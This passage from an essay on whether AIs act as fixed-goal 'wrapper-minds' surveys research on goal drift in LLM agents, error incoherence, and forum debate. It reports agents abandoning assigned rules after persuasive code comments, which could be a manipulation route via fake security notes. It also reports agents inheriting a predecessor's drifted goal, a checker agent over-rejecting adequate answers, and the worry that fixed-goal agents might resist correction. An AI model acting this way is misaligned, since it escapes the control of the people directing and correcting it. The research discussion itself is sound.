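But the experimenters found signs of a more mundane explanation, that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant.

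Those models date from 2024. Menon and colleagues found that newer ones showed practically no drift over 30 steps, even when emails and news stories pushed them towards the other goal. But several, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. They did so despite having been given the original goal, whereas a wrapper-mind would have no reason to take on its predecessor's goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

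Values from training also affect whether an agent follows its prompt. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 jobs in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' security tokens, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but was breaking it in every run by the ninth job. When the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly ever broke the rule.

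An agent that obeys such comments may be pursuing its assigned goal sensibly. Some comments looked like orders from the company's lawyers or security staff, so the agent might have concluded that its employer no longer wanted the rule. That doesn't easily explain why comments in the other direction had so little effect, unless they were less persuasive. It seems more likely that GPT-5 mini already favored security. Other models differed; Grok Code Fast 1, for example, drifted away from privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

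Without pressure of this kind, recent agents keep to an assigned goal very well. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 3D games from scratch, which took hours and around 1,000 model calls per game. A language model then reviewed samples of the agents' work and judged that 96% to 100% of operations, depending on the agent, still served the task. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last quarter.

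The agents' plans changed more than their goals. In the last quarter of the largest tasks, 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations followed its original plan, while all of them served the goal. Most of the other operations were work that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan. A good planner should adapt its plan like this, but such changes make drift harder to define. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities because of new intelligence.

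An agent can also lose its goal without acquiring another. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal is missing from the text the agent is now working from and cases where the goal is there but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. An agent told to protect a client's folder might forget the instruction, or remember it but protect the wrong folder, and neither mistake would suggest that it has a different goal.

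So over a single task, the best recent agents often have a fixed goal, but that goal doesn't always have overall control of what they do. Over an agent's lifetime, it is often unclear what the checks would apply to. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that an agent may work for days on one goal that someone else supplied, then stop when it has finished. Even agents with a memory that lasts between tasks typically still get their objectives from outside. If an agent builds a racing game on Monday and a fishing game on Tuesday, that doesn't mean it has changed its mind.

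### Is a failing AI pursuing the wrong goal?

If a capable AI were a wrapper-mind with the wrong goal, you might expect its failures to point consistently in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10:

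| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Half 11, half 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Half 7, half 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The first model errs in the same way each time, as an agent with the wrong goal might. The last model is also wrong every time, but its errors average out.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though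 about as accurate.

The effect of scale depended on the experiment. As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bigger transformers made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

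Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that AIs could still make consistent errors if developers reward the wrong thing in training.

The forum user RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that made only rare, random mistakes would score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the results mostly show incoherence falling as models get larger. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

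A co-author, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word had confused people and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, but still thought the measure was informative, because if an AI's failures vary from one attempt to the next, any bad goals it pursues are less likely to persist across time or across copies of the AI. Another commenter added that a competent agent with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so varied failures are evidence against that explanation. A third pointed out that random choices are sometimes best, as in rock-paper-scissors, where good players vary their moves on purpose.

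*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the finding about longer reasoning. A question may have only one answer that you can defend in a few lines, but several that you can defend at length. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers from any model.

Even if the measurements are sound, they aren't a direct test for a wrapper-mind. A darts player who wants only to hit the bullseye will still miss in all directions if their hand shakes. Consistent errors don't prove that an agent has the wrong goal either, since it might have a false belief. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes the useful experiment of reminding a model of its goal just before the decision it got wrong. If the model then decides correctly, it probably had the right goal and lost track of it.

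This also explains how errors could become less consistent during long tasks even though Bai and colleagues' agents stayed on task. They measured whether an agent was working on the right thing, not whether the work succeeded. Their best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on whether its games did what the specification asked.

### Two borderline cases

The commenter Darcey came up with the first case, a paperclip-maker that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. If people start clipping more sheets together, it makes bigger paperclips, because those now work better. It passes the checks for one goal and overall control, but whether its goal is fixed depends on how you describe it. The goal changes if you describe it as "make this bent piece of wire", but stays the same if you describe it as "make whatever people mean by paperclips".

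You could persuade the paperclip-making machine that paperclips should be bigger, but not that the world has enough of them, so it is still a wrapper-mind in the way that matters most. It is also easy to trick. Darcey points out that if people started calling something else "paperclips", the machine would make that instead.

The second case is a society that acts as a unit without any one member in control. The commenter interstice imagines an example, a civilisation of humanlike minds that have reached a bargain. Such a society has many goals, and none of them controls the others.

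For the last check, suppose five people share a house and agree to spend their money in fixed proportions on food, heating and the garden. Their spending would look like that of one person with steady tastes, but if one of them developed hay fever, they could renegotiate. A society is likewise open to revision if it can reopen its bargain, though it may not be if it has bound itself permanently. interstice also thinks a society of humanlike AIs would be safer to build than a wrapper-mind, because a small error in a wrapper-mind's goal could ruin everything, whereas humanlike AIs with slightly different designs might still reach a bargain we would like.

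Bargains like this can go wrong when members care too much about their own part. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents in which one agent checks the others' answers. The checker sometimes rejects answers that are good enough, because it puts too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The team then serves its shared goal badly, even though each agent has a clear goal of its own.

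### Building a wrapper-mind without being one

Vladimir Nesov, who thinks capable AIs will eventually build or become wrapper-minds, agrees that human values aren't like a wrapper-mind's goal, and expects the same of sufficiently humanlike AIs. But Nesov thinks it would be a good idea for humans or such AIs to eventually build a wrapper-mind to manage the universe for them. A person with many interests can do something similar on a small scale by leaving money to a trust whose only purpose is to maintain a lighthouse forever.

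According to Nesov, the real disagreement is about whether AIs with the wrong values would inevitably build or become wrapper-minds with the wrong goal. They might instead build one with a goal people liked, but Nesov thinks that would take a remarkable coincidence.

The commenter lc suggests that an agent with one fixed goal might be easy to build if you had an oracle that could answer any question about how to reach a goal. A few lines of code could repeatedly query the oracle for the action that would lead to the most paperclips, then carry out that action. Quintin Pope agrees that this would work with such an oracle, but doubts that training would produce one. Pope expects a system trained to pursue many goals to end up with many goals of its own, which would be hard to remove and replace with yours.

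Saebo and colleagues' results give some support to Pope. You can already run a language-model agent in a loop with the same instruction every time, but values from its training may still influence what it does. Checks on today's agents can't rule out that future developers could find a way to separate the planning from the values. They also can't show that an agent with many values would want a wrapper-mind. An agent that cares about several things and expects to learn more about them has a reason not to hand control to something it could never correct.

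### Changeable goals can be dangerous too

nostalgebraist hopes for AIs that are open to persuasion in the way people are. Donald Hobson replies that very few of the possible AIs without a fixed goal would be like that. Most would change their goals for reasons that make no sense to us, like the paperclip maximiser that a walrus in a hat could convert to staples. Hobson compares wrapper-minds to perfectly round nuclear bombs and other AIs to misshapen ones. The misshapen ones might fizzle out, but they are probably about as dangerous and much harder to analyse.

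Developers don't choose AIs at random from all possible AIs, so the walrus may be less of a worry than Hobson's argument suggests. An AI that learns from human writing might well pick up human ways of changing its mind. But Hobson is right that an agent isn't safe just because its goal can change. GPT-5 mini abandoned its instructions because of comments in a file, and Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could deliberately cause this with fake security concerns. Menon and colleagues also worry that an agent no one could talk out of its goal might resist correction by the people responsible for it.
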